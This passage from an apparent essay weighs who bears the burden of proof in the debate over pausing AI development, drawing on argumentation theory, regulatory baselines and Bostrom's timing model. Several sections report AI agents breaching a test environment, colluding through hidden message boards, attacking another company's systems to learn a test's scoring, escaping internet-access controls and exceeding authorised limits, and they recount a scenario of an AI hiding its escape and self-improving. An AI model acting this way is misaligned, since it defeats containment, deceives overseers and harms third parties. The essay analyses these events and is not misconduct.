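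Richards and colleagues object to reasoning of this kind when the loss is infinite. They compare it with Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even the tiniest chance of extinction would outweigh everything else. They write that anyone who really accepted this should want to stop all AI research at once, and perhaps to bomb data centres.

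The example avoids the objection because its loss is finite, and a risk below 1 per cent would not justify the precaution. But the threshold falls as the loss grows. If extinction counts as 10,000 instead of 100, perhaps because it would also prevent future generations, any risk above 0.01 per cent justifies the precaution, and people can easily make up probabilities that small. Anyone who relies on this arithmetic therefore has to defend both the probability and the size of the loss.

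Richards and colleagues also compare rogue AI with an asteroid strike, which could wipe out humanity but on which governments spend relatively little. The arithmetic supports this comparison, since a very small risk justifies only a small expense. They accept some research into unlikely extinctions but oppose making extinction by AI a global priority, because it would draw the limited attention of governments and researchers away from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. In the terms of the example, they think the precaution costs more than 1.

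Vredenburgh raises a problem about what to count as a single decision. She is discussing the precautionary principle, but the problem also arises here. Suppose that companies release fifty models, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The expected loss from any one model is 0.1, so a precaution costing 1 is not worth taking for that model alone. The expected loss from all fifty is about 5, so a single precaution that covered the whole series would be well worth taking. Someone who judges the models one at a time will approve all fifty. The principle does not determine how many decisions to consider together, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will take the longer view, given how they have dealt with climate change.

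### The breach of Hugging Face as evidence

Arguments about whether AI could escape control used to concern events that had not happened. After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, people could cite a real one, as Amodei did. A forum user called random developer saw it as a sign that models can pass information from one run to the next, because the agents had left messages for one another on secret boards. On this view, AI systems could start to change faster than companies release new versions.

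METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published its investigation of the incident in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

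The breach resembles the beginning of a story Yudkowsky had told on the podcast. In Koçak and colleagues' reconstruction, he describes an AI that finds security flaws and uses them to reach the internet, since asking a human for help would be slow and might raise the alarm. It then hides its escape and improves itself on a poorly guarded cluster of computers until it is clever enough to kill everyone. OpenAI's agents found and exploited such flaws, but the breach did not show that an escaped AI can improve itself to that point.

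Even so, the breach counts against two of Andreessen's premises. He said that arguments for existential risk have no testable content, but at least one step in Yudkowsky's story has now happened much as Yudkowsky described. Andreessen also saw a contradiction in a machine that is powerful yet pursues a goal blindly. If METR is right, the agents were skilled enough to break into another company's systems and did so largely to learn how a test was marked.

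The breach weakened the other side's best arguments much less. Its victim survived, which is compatible with LeCun's view that countermeasures will keep pace. The breach is also compatible with the checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe, because people still build the data centres and supply the power. But it does suggest that checkpoints can fail, since the agents escaped a test that was supposed to contain them.

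The 5 per cent example shows roughly how far such evidence should change somebody's estimate. Suppose a breach like this is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. A person who began at 5 per cent should then move to about 9.5 per cent, and would have a stronger reason to take the precaution while still expecting no catastrophe. A person who began at 0.1 per cent should move to about 0.2 per cent, which is still well below the 1 per cent threshold. The factor of two is only an assumption, but with any modest factor, people who disagreed widely before July would still disagree afterwards.

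Cappelen and colleagues had considered what kind of accident would persuade people to ban more powerful AI. It should be large and clearly caused by an AI system, and people should not be able to believe that a small adjustment would have prevented it. In the Hugging Face breach, the cause was clear, but the damage was limited and people can blame the test environment instead of the models. A small accident can still change policy. Cappelen and colleagues note that the meltdown at Three Mile Island injured nobody but made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States. The Hugging Face breach has not yet had a similar effect. Companies that blame the test environment are claiming that a better one would have contained the models, and they will have to support that claim when they test stronger models.

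## The view that neither side holds the default until it is assigned

Companies that blame the test environment for the Hugging Face breach owe other people a reason, but nobody can penalise them for withholding it unless a court, a regulator or a contract gives somebody that power. Likewise, ControlAI can't make Trump defend his claim that no disaster will happen, and Trump can't make ControlAI keep quiet until it has proved the danger. On one view, this is because neither the builders nor their critics hold the default until somebody with authority assigns it to one of them.

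### Presumptions without an authority

Rules of presumption work in court because someone has drawn them up and can enforce them. The English philosopher Alfred Sidgwick argued in *Fallacies* (1884) that open argument has no such authority. Godden and Walton quote his point that people in general can't be expected to follow whatever "this man or the other" considers a fair presumption.

Someone who fails to meet a burden of proof in court may lose money or a claim to a house. Outside court, Sidgwick wrote, putting the burden in the wrong place only leaves the claim untested and an inquiring audience unconvinced. Asking someone for proof is therefore "to request it as a favour". He also suspected that Whately's presumption for existing institutions might be only an appeal to popular opinion.

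Sidgwick started instead from the fact that an unsupported claim may be true or false. An audience doesn't have to disprove it, but can't condemn it just because the speaker gave no reason. He thought that how much proof to ask for depends on how likely the speaker is to be mistaken or lying, and on how important the claim is.

Two of these tests treat the sides in the AI dispute alike. The claims that superintelligence will kill everyone and that it will be safe are both very important, and both concern a machine nobody has built, so either speaker could easily be mistaken. The test of falsification gives some reason to ask more of the companies, because they profit if the public believes them and they hold evidence that outsiders can't see. That is a reason to check the companies' claims, but critics still have to support their own.

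Sidgwick's objection is weaker where people have accepted a procedure. Members of the House of Commons accept its rules by serving there, which is why Sobel needs a majority to pass his bill, while his opponents don't need one to block it. The public dispute over AI has no procedure that everyone has accepted.

Eveline Feteris, an argumentation theorist at the University of Amsterdam, came to a similar conclusion about Whately. In the journal Cogency (2010), she argued that his rule fails in mixed disputes where the parties recognise no common status quo. The rule makes the challenger prove two things while the defender of the existing arrangement can wait, which she thinks is unequal when both have taken a position. It also assumes that people start from an existing arrangement, whereas they often start from a problem and look for the best of several solutions. If the parties did all recognise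 the same status quo, the question of who must argue first would seldom come up, because nobody bothers to defend what everyone accepts.

Feteris still finds a limited use for the rule, which can settle who goes first if both parties agree to apply it. A judge can break a deadlock over who begins, but in everyday discussions the parties have to resolve it themselves, and if they can't, one of them must start anyway. Amodei did roughly this in September 2026, when he published his case for slowing down without waiting for anyone to agree that it was his turn. His going first is not evidence that the critics of development had the burden and the companies had none.

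Giving both sides an equal burden of proof doesn't settle what should happen if neither meets it. When a plaintiff proves nothing, the judge dismisses the claim and things stay as they were. In the AI dispute, people disagree about what keeping things as they were would mean, so they need another way to decide what to do.

### Burdens in deliberation

Walton (2010) argues in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs* that a deliberation, unlike a persuasion dialogue, begins with no burden of proof. It opens with a shared problem, such as where to have dinner. People collect facts and suggest ideas that nobody has yet committed to defending. Once somebody advocates one idea as the best solution, the others can ask for reasons, and the discussion becomes a persuasion dialogue. The burden of proof applies only during this middle stage. When the time comes to decide, the group should adopt the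 proposal with the strongest arguments.

This standard gives the existing arrangement no special protection. In discussing a debate over car insurance in Rhode Island, Walton considered whether a new system only slightly better than the old one would justify the change. He treated the cost of changing as one more bad consequence to weigh against the proposal. On his account, Koopman and Frazier could count the disruption from a pause against it, but the fact that companies are already building would add no further weight to their case.

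A case about imported medicine shows how he dealt with danger. Patients in the United States had died after taking drugs made with contaminated heparin, a blood thinner. A member of a congressional committee complained that the Food and Drug Administration had to show at the border that an imported ingredient was unsafe, and suggested making the importer prove it safe instead.

Walton considered treating grave public dangers as a special class of decision, in which the person who wants to go ahead carries a heavier burden before discussion begins. He rejected this idea because he thought the danger would come out anyway when people argued about the proposal. He also noted that in the heparin case, the question under discussion was itself where to put the burden.

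He preferred to shift the burden during the argument. Someone who warns of serious and irreversible harm must first offer at least a scintilla of evidence, meaning a single argument in support. Whoever wants to go ahead must then give evidence of safety, and how much they need depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm and the benefits of the action. An importer could therefore end up with the larger burden, but only after somebody had given a reason to worry.

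The Hugging Face breach is probably a scintilla of evidence that people could lose control of advanced AI, so on this account developers would now have to give evidence of safety. This resembles Weeramantry's rule, except that it applies to both sides. If an opponent of a pause offers some evidence that people would die waiting for cures, the pause's supporters have to answer. But Walton doesn't say how to combine the three factors, and the old disagreement returns when people apply them. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible will ask developers for very little evidence, while Yudkowsky would ask for more than any developer could give.

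### Proposing and recommending

On Walton's account, a person who merely floats an idea takes on no obligation. He and two colleagues later wrote that someone who fails to defend a proposal should not even have to withdraw it, since new information might make it defensible. Godden and Wells (2022) disagree in *Burdens of Proposing*. They accept that nobody has a position to defend when a deliberation opens, but argue that people who then put forward options take on some responsibility for them.

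They distinguish recommending an option from proposing it. A person who recommends an option holds that the group should take it, and must be ready to show this and to answer anyone who says that another option is better. A person who proposes an option holds only that the group could take it. If challenged, the proposer must show that the option is possible in four senses:

- it is physically and technically possible;
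- the group may do it, for example because no rule forbids it;
- it would serve the group's goal or solve its problem;
- the group has the time and resources to carry it out.

Godden and Wells illustrate these duties with a group at a conference in East Lansing, Michigan, choosing where to have dinner. John suggests the Hard Rock Cafe, and the others take it as a joke because the nearest one is in Chicago. David suggests the Faculty Club, although the group believes it admits only members and turns students away. Matt then says he is a member and can sign the students in. This saves the proposal, but David still shouldn't have made it, because he couldn't have defended it himself. Jean handles a similar problem better. She says they could go to a good Italian restaurant if it weren't so far away, and Peter replies that he has brought a minivan.

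The distinction clarifies much of the argument over a pause. Amodei made two objections when he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, people should stop considering it, but if it is only undesirable, it remains an option and the argument is about whether another option would be better.

Someone who merely proposes a pause can easily show that companies are able to stop, since some paused training in 2026. A legislature may order a pause, but rival companies that agreed to one among themselves might violate competition law. Whether a pause would reduce the risk depends on what researchers would do with the time, and Amodei himself has become more hopeful since 2023 about what they could do.

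Feasibility is the hardest test, and it depends on who would pause. One company can stop alone, but a worldwide halt requires governments to agree and then catch anyone who cheats. Hanson expects this to become harder as the cost of computing falls.

Supporters can also make their proposal conditional, as Jean did. Scott Alexander asked Amodei about a hypothetical pause that every relevant party joined. Replying that some won't join doesn't answer his question, just as the distance to Jean's restaurant doesn't show whether it is any good.

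Sanders and Casar recommend a pause in their bill, which goes further than proposing one, so they must show that it would be better than the alternatives, including Amodei's slower pace and a licensing system without a pause. A supporter of the bill who shows only that a pause is possible has met the burden of proposing one, but not of recommending it.

A company that wants to start a large training run would easily pass most of the proposer's tests. It has the chips and the money, and American law allows the run. Whether the run serves the goal depends on whose goal it is. A more powerful model probably helps the company keep up with its rivals, but it may not help a public that mainly wants to avoid losing control of AI. Godden and Wells have in mind people trying to solve a problem together, and the company and the public may not be trying to solve the same problem.

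When the company starts the run, it goes from considering an option to choosing one, so it should be able to meet the standard for a recommendation. It would have to say why training the model now is better than training a smaller one, or than first repairing the weaknesses that let earlier agents escape. Under Godden and Wells's account, however, people acquire burdens by putting something to a group and meeting an objection, so a company can avoid the burden by training a model without consulting anybody.

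Godden and Wells also let the people deliberating judge what counts as enough proof. Everyone knows who those people are at a conference dinner, but nobody has settled who they are for a training run. They might be the company's directors, the voters of one country or everyone the model could harm, and each group would accept different evidence.

### Arguing about priors

Some people in online debates about an AI pause want to stop talking about the burden of proof. They would rather have each side state its prior and explain where it came from. A prior is how probable a side thought a claim was, or how good it thought a policy was, before looking at the evidence. They complain that assigning the burden tends to end the conversation, because it implies that the side without the burden has nothing to do.

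They also complain that the phrase can hide an assumption. Someone who says that supporters of vaccines have the burden of proof because it is unusual to put something in your body has already chosen to group vaccines with other things people put in their bodies. He could have grouped them with other medical measures that scientists agree on, and started from a more favourable view.

AI raises the same problem of comparison. Somebody who sees it as one more new technology will start out against a pause, since people have seldom needed to stop a technology altogether, while somebody who compares it with a meteor heading for Earth will start out in favour. A third person might begin from surveys of experts. All of them would have to defend their starting point, which is better than announcing that the other side must make its case first. On the question of fact, Andreessen and Yudkowsky would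 both have to say how likely they think catastrophe is and why.

But priors can end a conversation too. If Ruth says her prior is high and Omar says his is low, neither has given the other a reason to change their mind. The phrase "burden of proof" also need not favour anyone, since both sides have one in a mixed dispute.

Prior beliefs about the danger of advanced AI don't settle policy, since people who agree on the facts can still disagree about a pause. They also don't settle what companies may do before a policy is decided.

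### Development during the discussion

Training runs don't stop while people discuss who should justify them, so if neither side holds the default, companies can go on building without having to win the argument. This view would then favour the builders, although it sounds neutral.

This objection is right about the effect. Sidgwick saw an unconvinced audience as the only penalty for avoiding an argument, and a company can accept that as long as it doesn't need the audience's permission. But the company's advantage comes from the law, which in the United States lets people build what it does not forbid. Lawmakers have therefore already assigned one default, which is what may happen while people disagree, and they could change it. The fact that building continues in the meantime is no extra reason to allow it.

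The objection shows that somebody with authority should decide what happens during the discussion and give reasons for the choice, but not that the builders must bear the burden of proof. Courts regularly make this kind of decision. A judge can compare the harm each side would suffer if an order turned out to be a mistake, then order one party to hold off until the trial without deciding who is right.

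The International Court of Justice did something similar in June 1973, when it told France that, while the case over its nuclear tests continued, it should avoid tests that would drop radioactive fallout on New Zealand. France went on testing in the atmosphere that summer and the next. An interim rule would likewise protect people from a dangerous training run only if the company complied or someone could force it to.

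An interim rule also changes who gains from delay. While the law allows companies to build advanced AI, they benefit from a long discussion. If the law temporarily halted building, delay would benefit their critics and harm people who hoped for new medicines. In each case the side that benefits has little reason to finish the discussion, so whoever makes the rule should also set a date for reviewing it.

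### Rules that assign the burden

Some companies have assigned the burden to themselves. When OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026, it said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Under this rule, training stays paused until the company makes the case for resuming it.

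In other dangerous industries, builders make their case in a standard form called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, a company can't operate an offshore oil platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case. An AI developer could write one for a training run, but OpenAI's promise leaves it to judge whether its own case is good enough. The outside evaluators it has promised to admit may find weaknesses, but access to the company's work doesn't give them the power to stop it.

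Anthropic once accepted a similar burden and then reduced it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

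The change adds an exception and also shifts the burden of proof. Missing safeguards were enough to stop the work under the old pledge, but under the new policy someone who wants Anthropic to stop must also show that it is well ahead of its rivals. When rivals are close, the presumption favours continuing. Anthropic can defend this with the familiar argument against stopping alone. Amodei later promised to stop if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but this doesn't restore the old burden, because the old pledge required stopping whenever the company lacked the means to ensure safety.

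These rules have an authority behind them, as Sidgwick required, but in each case the authority is the company the rule is supposed to restrain. The company can rewrite its rule when following it becomes expensive. The rule also doesn't bind rivals that never adopted it, and OpenAI's promise gives nobody a reason to demand the same of xAI.

A law can bind companies that would rather not comply. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must show that an AI system for certain high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. For most of these uses, the company does the assessment itself.

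The Act also creates presumptions of the kind that Sidgwick thought only an institution could create. If a high-risk system follows standards that the EU has recognised, regulators must presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover. If a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, regulators presume that its capabilities are great enough to bring extra duties, without anyone first having to show that the model is dangerous. A company that disagrees has to argue that its model is an exception.

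Amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the required assessments for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Since August 2025, companies have had to assess and reduce serious risks from the largest general-purpose models, but they don't need approval before training. A breach like the one at Hugging Face could therefore happen in Europe before anyone had to prove anything to a regulator.

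Even where the Act applies, it settles only what companies must do. A citizen who thinks it puts the burden in the wrong place can still argue for changing it, and pointing out that it is the law does not answer her. The Act covers any company that puts its AI on the European market, wherever the company is based, but a developer in the United States or China that never sold there would owe European regulators nothing. The Act also exempts AI that serves only military purposes, so a European government could build such a system for its own army without having to show the regulators anything.

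## Whether the status quo is a state of the world or a course of events

A legislature that wants to keep things as they are while people argue about AI has to choose between preserving the present state of the world, in which nobody has a superintelligence, and leaving events on their present course, in which several companies are trying to build one.

Preserving the current state of the world differs from letting events take their course whenever something is already changing. Suppose a stream is wearing away the end of Ruth and Omar's garden by half a metre a year, and Ruth wants to build a wall. Omar says she is interfering with the stream, and Ruth says she is keeping the garden as it is. Both are right, because the wall preserves the garden by stopping the erosion that would otherwise continue. Miotti argues like Ruth when he calls for laws to keep the world free of superintelligence.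 Koopman and Frazier argue like Omar when they treat a pause as the interruption that must be justified.

### How American regulators describe doing nothing

American agencies face the same choice whenever they estimate what a proposed rule would achieve. Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, explains how to make these estimates. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 circular with a draft revision and found that both encourage agencies to forecast the world without the rule, allowing for changes in markets and other regulations. President Trump has since revoked the executive order that led to the revision (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*), but the two versions agree on this point. The Environmental Protection Agency likewise defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world "absent the proposed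 regulation" (EPA (2017)).

Regulators therefore extend the trend, with good reason. The wall saves five metres of Ruth's garden if she compares the result with how the garden would be in ten years without it, but nothing if she compares it with the garden today. A ban on superintelligence would look just as pointless if we assumed the present would continue unchanged, since there is no superintelligence now.

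This approach helps developers less than they might expect. An agency that forecasts continued development must also forecast the consequences. If it forecasts catastrophe, it must credit a ban with preventing one. Trump can't appeal to the present course as the baseline and then leave out its dangers without giving a reason. The baseline also carries no presumption in its favor. The agency measures costs and benefits from it, but departing from it does not in itself count for or against a rule.

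The baseline also depends on what the government is deciding. If Congress doesn't act on a proposed ban, companies go on building, but if a regulator doesn't approve a licence under the Sanders and Casar bill, the company doesn't deploy the system. Someone who wants continued development to be the baseline under every law would have to argue against the licensing law itself.

Environmental reviewers have dealt with both situations. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects they carry out or approve, and to compare each project with an alternative of "no action". In *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), the Council on Environmental Quality told agencies to interpret "no action" according to the kind of decision. If an agency is updating a plan for land it already manages,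 no action means continuing the present management, because imagining no management at all would be a "useless academic exercise". If the proposal is for a new project, no action means that the project doesn't happen.

Agencies also had to count what other people would predictably do. If refusing a railway would lead someone to build a road and run lorries on it, reviewers had to include that traffic. By the same reasoning, a review of a halt to American AI development would have to include any AI development that rivals would predictably carry out instead.

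The council has since withdrawn this guidance, and a private company's training run needs no federal approval that would start a review. Applied to AI, the guidance's distinction is clear in the extreme cases. A company that keeps running the models people already use is continuing an existing activity, while a plan to build a superintelligence is a new project. Most of the dispute concerns the training runs in between, and *Defining the no-action alternative for National Environmental Policy Act analyses*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calls the meaning of no action "ambiguous" for continuing activities.

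Calling the status quo a course of events is even more ambiguous when the activity is growing, because the person still has to say which course. Suppose loggers cut 25 acres of a forest two years ago, 50 last year and 100 this year. Carrying on could mean cutting another 100 acres a year or doubling the cut each year. Over the next three years, the first comes to 300 acres and the second to 1,400. A regulator who wanted to hold AI development to its present course would have to choose among holding spending steady, holding the rate of improvement steady, and letting both keep growing as they have.

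Circular A-4 fits AI better because it calls for a forecast, but forecasts of AI differ widely. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, recommends that agencies admit uncertainty about the baseline and, where necessary, compare every option with several baselines. For a ban on superintelligence, one baseline might assume that AI levels off soon, another that it improves gradually under people's control, and a third that it escapes that control. The ban would achieve little in the first case, would deprive people of the benefits in the second and could save everyone in the third. Using several baselines would stop an analyst from winning the argument by choosing one forecast without saying so, though it would not show which forecast is right.

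### When the label decides the outcome

People can agree about a forecast and still reach opposite decisions because they mean different things by "status quo". Suppose everyone agrees that building superintelligence has a 95 per cent chance of turning out better than prohibiting it, and that nobody may change the status quo without showing, with 99 per cent confidence, that the change is better.

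If the status quo is a world without superintelligence, building it is the change. Building has a 95 per cent chance of being better, short of the 99 per cent the test requires, so the prohibition stands. If the status quo is continued development, prohibition is the change. Prohibition has only a 5 per cent chance of being better, so it fails the test too and the companies go on building. At every probability between 1 and 99 per cent, neither change passes, so the outcome depends on which status quo is chosen.

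| Chance that building is better | Result if the status quo is a world without superintelligence | Result if the status quo is continued development |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | Build | Build |
| 95% | Prohibit | Build |
| 50% | Prohibit | Build |
| 5% | Prohibit | Build |
| 0.5% | Prohibit | Prohibit |

The size of this range depends on the standard of proof. If the standard is 75 per cent, the label decides the outcome only when the chance that the change is better is between 25 and 75 per cent. Under the preponderance of the evidence, the lowest standard Walton listed, a change only has to be more likely than not to be better, so the label matters only in a tie. Arguing over who has the burden is therefore most worthwhile when the standard is already very high. The October 2025 statement sets a very high standard for developers, and Thierer sets a fairly high one for their critics.

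Comparing expected values leads to the same decision whichever option is labeled the change. Suppose that building has a 95% chance of leaving people better off by 100 and a 5% chance of leaving them worse off by 1,000. The expected gain from building is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45. Someone who treats prohibition as the change gets an expected gain of −45 from prohibiting, and so should also choose to build. If the loss were 3,000, the expected gain from building would be 95 − 150, or −55, and prohibition would be the better choice under either label.

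This calculation can set a very demanding standard for building. If the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, building is worthwhile only when the chance that it turns out better exceeds 99 per cent. Prohibition is then worthwhile as soon as its chance of being better exceeds 1 per cent. The two thresholds always add up to 100 per cent, so no estimate of the stakes could justify applying the 99 per cent threshold to whichever option is called the change. The cost of making a change, such as abandoning half-built data centres, also belongs in the calculation, and it is the same whatever people call the status quo.

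Expected value doesn't resolve disagreements about the probabilities and the stakes, but it does direct the argument to them.

### Russian roulette or surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a world without superintelligence is also dangerous, and that we have to choose between "different risky trajectories". He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a heart patient. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death, and the risks add up until the disease kills the patient. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics have made with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger loses nothing. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and he expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow.

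He treats the world without superintelligence as a course of events. He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With a safe one, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the limit would fall to about 33 per cent.

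Never launching is an extreme alternative, so Bostrom also asks how long it would be worth waiting for researchers to make the technology safer. In most of the cases he models, it is worth waiting a few years at most. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he often recommends developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. He also models a decision-maker who tests the system and launches only when the results are good enough. Like Ball, Bostrom thinks researchers learn most by building the technology, but he uses this to argue for a pause late in development.

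Bostrom's basic model exaggerates the case against short delays because, to reach an average of 40 remaining years of life, it gives everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying in every year before launch. At that rate about 200 million people would die in the first year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the model makes waiting another year worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. With the real death rate, about 0.6 points would be enough. (This is slightly below the 0.75 points in the earlier calculation about delay because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway.) The error shrinks as today's population ages.

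The best length of delay also depends on what else happens without superintelligence. Bostrom's basic model holds death rates constant until launch. When he lets them fall steeply for some other reason, the best delay gets longer, and much longer if people care almost as much about the distant future as about the near one. Miotti and others who would ban only superintelligence expect ordinary AI to go on improving medicine. If they are right, death rates during a delay would be lower than Bostrom's basic model assumes.

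In *Full speed ahead*, one of the replies, the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that people should weigh the benefits of an action as well as its dangers. He calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationist and notes that Bostrom has not withdrawn his earlier view that a premature superintelligence could well cause human extinction.

A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom doesn't state his most important assumptions up front, and that he makes the comparison with surgery without saying whom it would suit. The most important assumption is that only people alive now count. In a note with the paper's online version, Bostrom says that he has set aside the perspective of reducing existential risk, and he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

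The comparison with surgery depends on that assumption. Each person alive today is like the heart patient, because they will die without some great advance in medicine, but humanity as a whole is not, because new people are born as others die. Somebody who cares mainly about whether there will be people in a thousand years could still think of a launch as Russian roulette, though they would also have to consider the other dangers that Bostrom expects to grow. The patient also decides only for himself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, including young and healthy people for whom waiting is less risky. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, and that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch.

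In one part of the paper, Bostrom uses continued development as his baseline, measuring launch dates from when a launch would have happened "by default". If AI powerful enough to launch would normally take five years to build and he recommends launching after 1.3 years, he records a wait of −3.7 years. He recommends launching sooner than the default in some cases and later in others. He uses the default only as the zero point of his scale and makes no presumption in favor of the pace that companies have chosen.

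### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) had already criticised status quo bias in *The Reversal Test*, a paper about whether people should enhance human intelligence. They define the bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and under 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, about 58 per cent preferred to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the more reliable service.

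The reversal test is used to detect this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad is asked whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few values of a quantity have that property, so Bostrom and Ord put the burden on this defender of the status quo to explain why the present amount is one of them. Whately put the burden on the critic of the status quo.

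Somebody who opposes Amodei's slowdown should say whether they would also oppose a government programme to double the pace of AI development. If they would, they think the pace of 2026 is about right, and they need to explain how it came to be right. Huang passes this test easily because he wants AI developed as fast as possible. Amodei also passes because he thinks the present pace is too fast. But he rejects a complete stop too, so he has to give reasons for believing that the best pace lies somewhere between stopping and today's speed.

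A defender of the present pace could answer that the market has found the best pace. Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar argument, that evolution has given people the best amount of intelligence. They reply that evolution favours traits that help people reproduce, which need not make their lives go well. Competition likewise rewards companies for getting ahead of each other, and a pace that helps them do so need not be best for everybody else.

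Amodei's proposed limits on AI that improves itself show how hard it can be to say what counts as the present pace. If AI speeds up research, the pace will rise unless somebody intervenes, so a limit could preserve the pace of 2026. Bostrom and Ord extend their test to cover cases like this. They imagine that a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain and that a permanent gene therapy offsets the damage. If the poison later disappears, it would be absurd to put it back to keep intelligence where it was. They conclude that the therapy would have been worth having even without the poison.

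Someone who would accept a limit only because AI had doubled the speed of research can similarly be asked whether they would lift it if the extra speed later vanished. If they would keep it, they should favour a slower pace now. If they would lift it, they do think today's pace is about right, and they still owe the explanation.

The test is less useful for judging superintelligence itself. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. A company can therefore use the test to ask why the next model should be worse than the present one, but not to show that a machine far more capable than any human would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord also accept an appeal to risk as an answer to the test, provided that the feared losses outweigh the gains that might be missed,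 and a supporter of prohibition would make that appeal.

The result also depends on which quantity people choose. A pause cuts the pace of development from full speed to zero but leaves the capability of the most advanced AI unchanged. If people choose capability, whoever wants the pause has to explain why today's level is better than a slightly lower or higher one.

### Whether the course is fixed

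The stream in Ruth's garden will keep eroding the bank without anyone deciding that it should, whereas companies decide whether to continue a training run, and several times in 2026 they decided not to. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

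In September OpenAI went further and stopped training its most capable models after one of its agents got past the controls on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These pauses refute the idea that nobody can stop, but they are much weaker evidence that the industry as a whole would change course. Each company stopped some of its own work, for its own reasons, after something had gone wrong. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The pauses delayed particular runs and releases, and no company gave up the aim of building more powerful models.

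A regulator who followed Circular A-4 would include pauses like these in the forecast of what happens without a new law. This would make the baseline less steep than a line drawn through past progress. A compulsory pause would then add less safety and less cost, since companies would have stopped some of the work anyway. How much less depends on whether companies would keep pausing as competition increased, and a few months of evidence can't settle that.

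In November Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", but he also urged the industry to question whether it is inevitable. He said a good future was possible but would probably require the whole industry to act in "meaningfully different" ways from the "default path", according to Common Dreams. Like MIRI, Wang uses "default" for a forecast. His remark is evidence that somebody in charge of the work thinks the course can change, but he didn't say his own company would change it.

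Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, made that complaint. He said that Wang had offered no alternative, and proposed that developers stop training new frontier models immediately and that an international deal be negotiated with China. This would "let society catch its breath" and adapt to the technology it already has. Fithian can also answer the reversal test by saying that people need time to adjust to each advance before the next one arrives, without claiming that the AI of 2026 is the best possible. Bostrom and Ord accept the burdens of a transition as a legitimate reason for keeping the status quo, though they warn that people easily exaggerate them. Fithian would still have to say how long the adjustment should take and what would show that it was over.

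## Who counts as proposing a change

Fithian called for developers to stop training new models in response to Wang, who had written that superintelligence "is arriving". Fithian's call sounds like a proposal for change, so it seems natural to ask him for reasons first, but he could say that Wang's industry is planning the change and that he is only objecting to it.

People can define the proponent in at least three ways, as whoever started the argument, whoever asked others to consider something, or whoever would change the world, even without saying anything. Ruth was the proponent in all three senses because she brought up the oak, asked Omar to agree and wanted to cut the tree down. In disputes between AI companies and their critics, one side seldom meets all three definitions.

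### Starting the argument

Gary Cronkhite, an American communication scholar, argued in 1966 that the burden of proof falls on whoever starts a dispute. Godden and Walton quote him as saying that a person who attacks a position "automatically awards the presumption" to it. The other side need not respond until the attacker has made a prima facie case. Cronkhite's rule can be applied without deciding what the status quo is, because it depends only on which position somebody attacked first.

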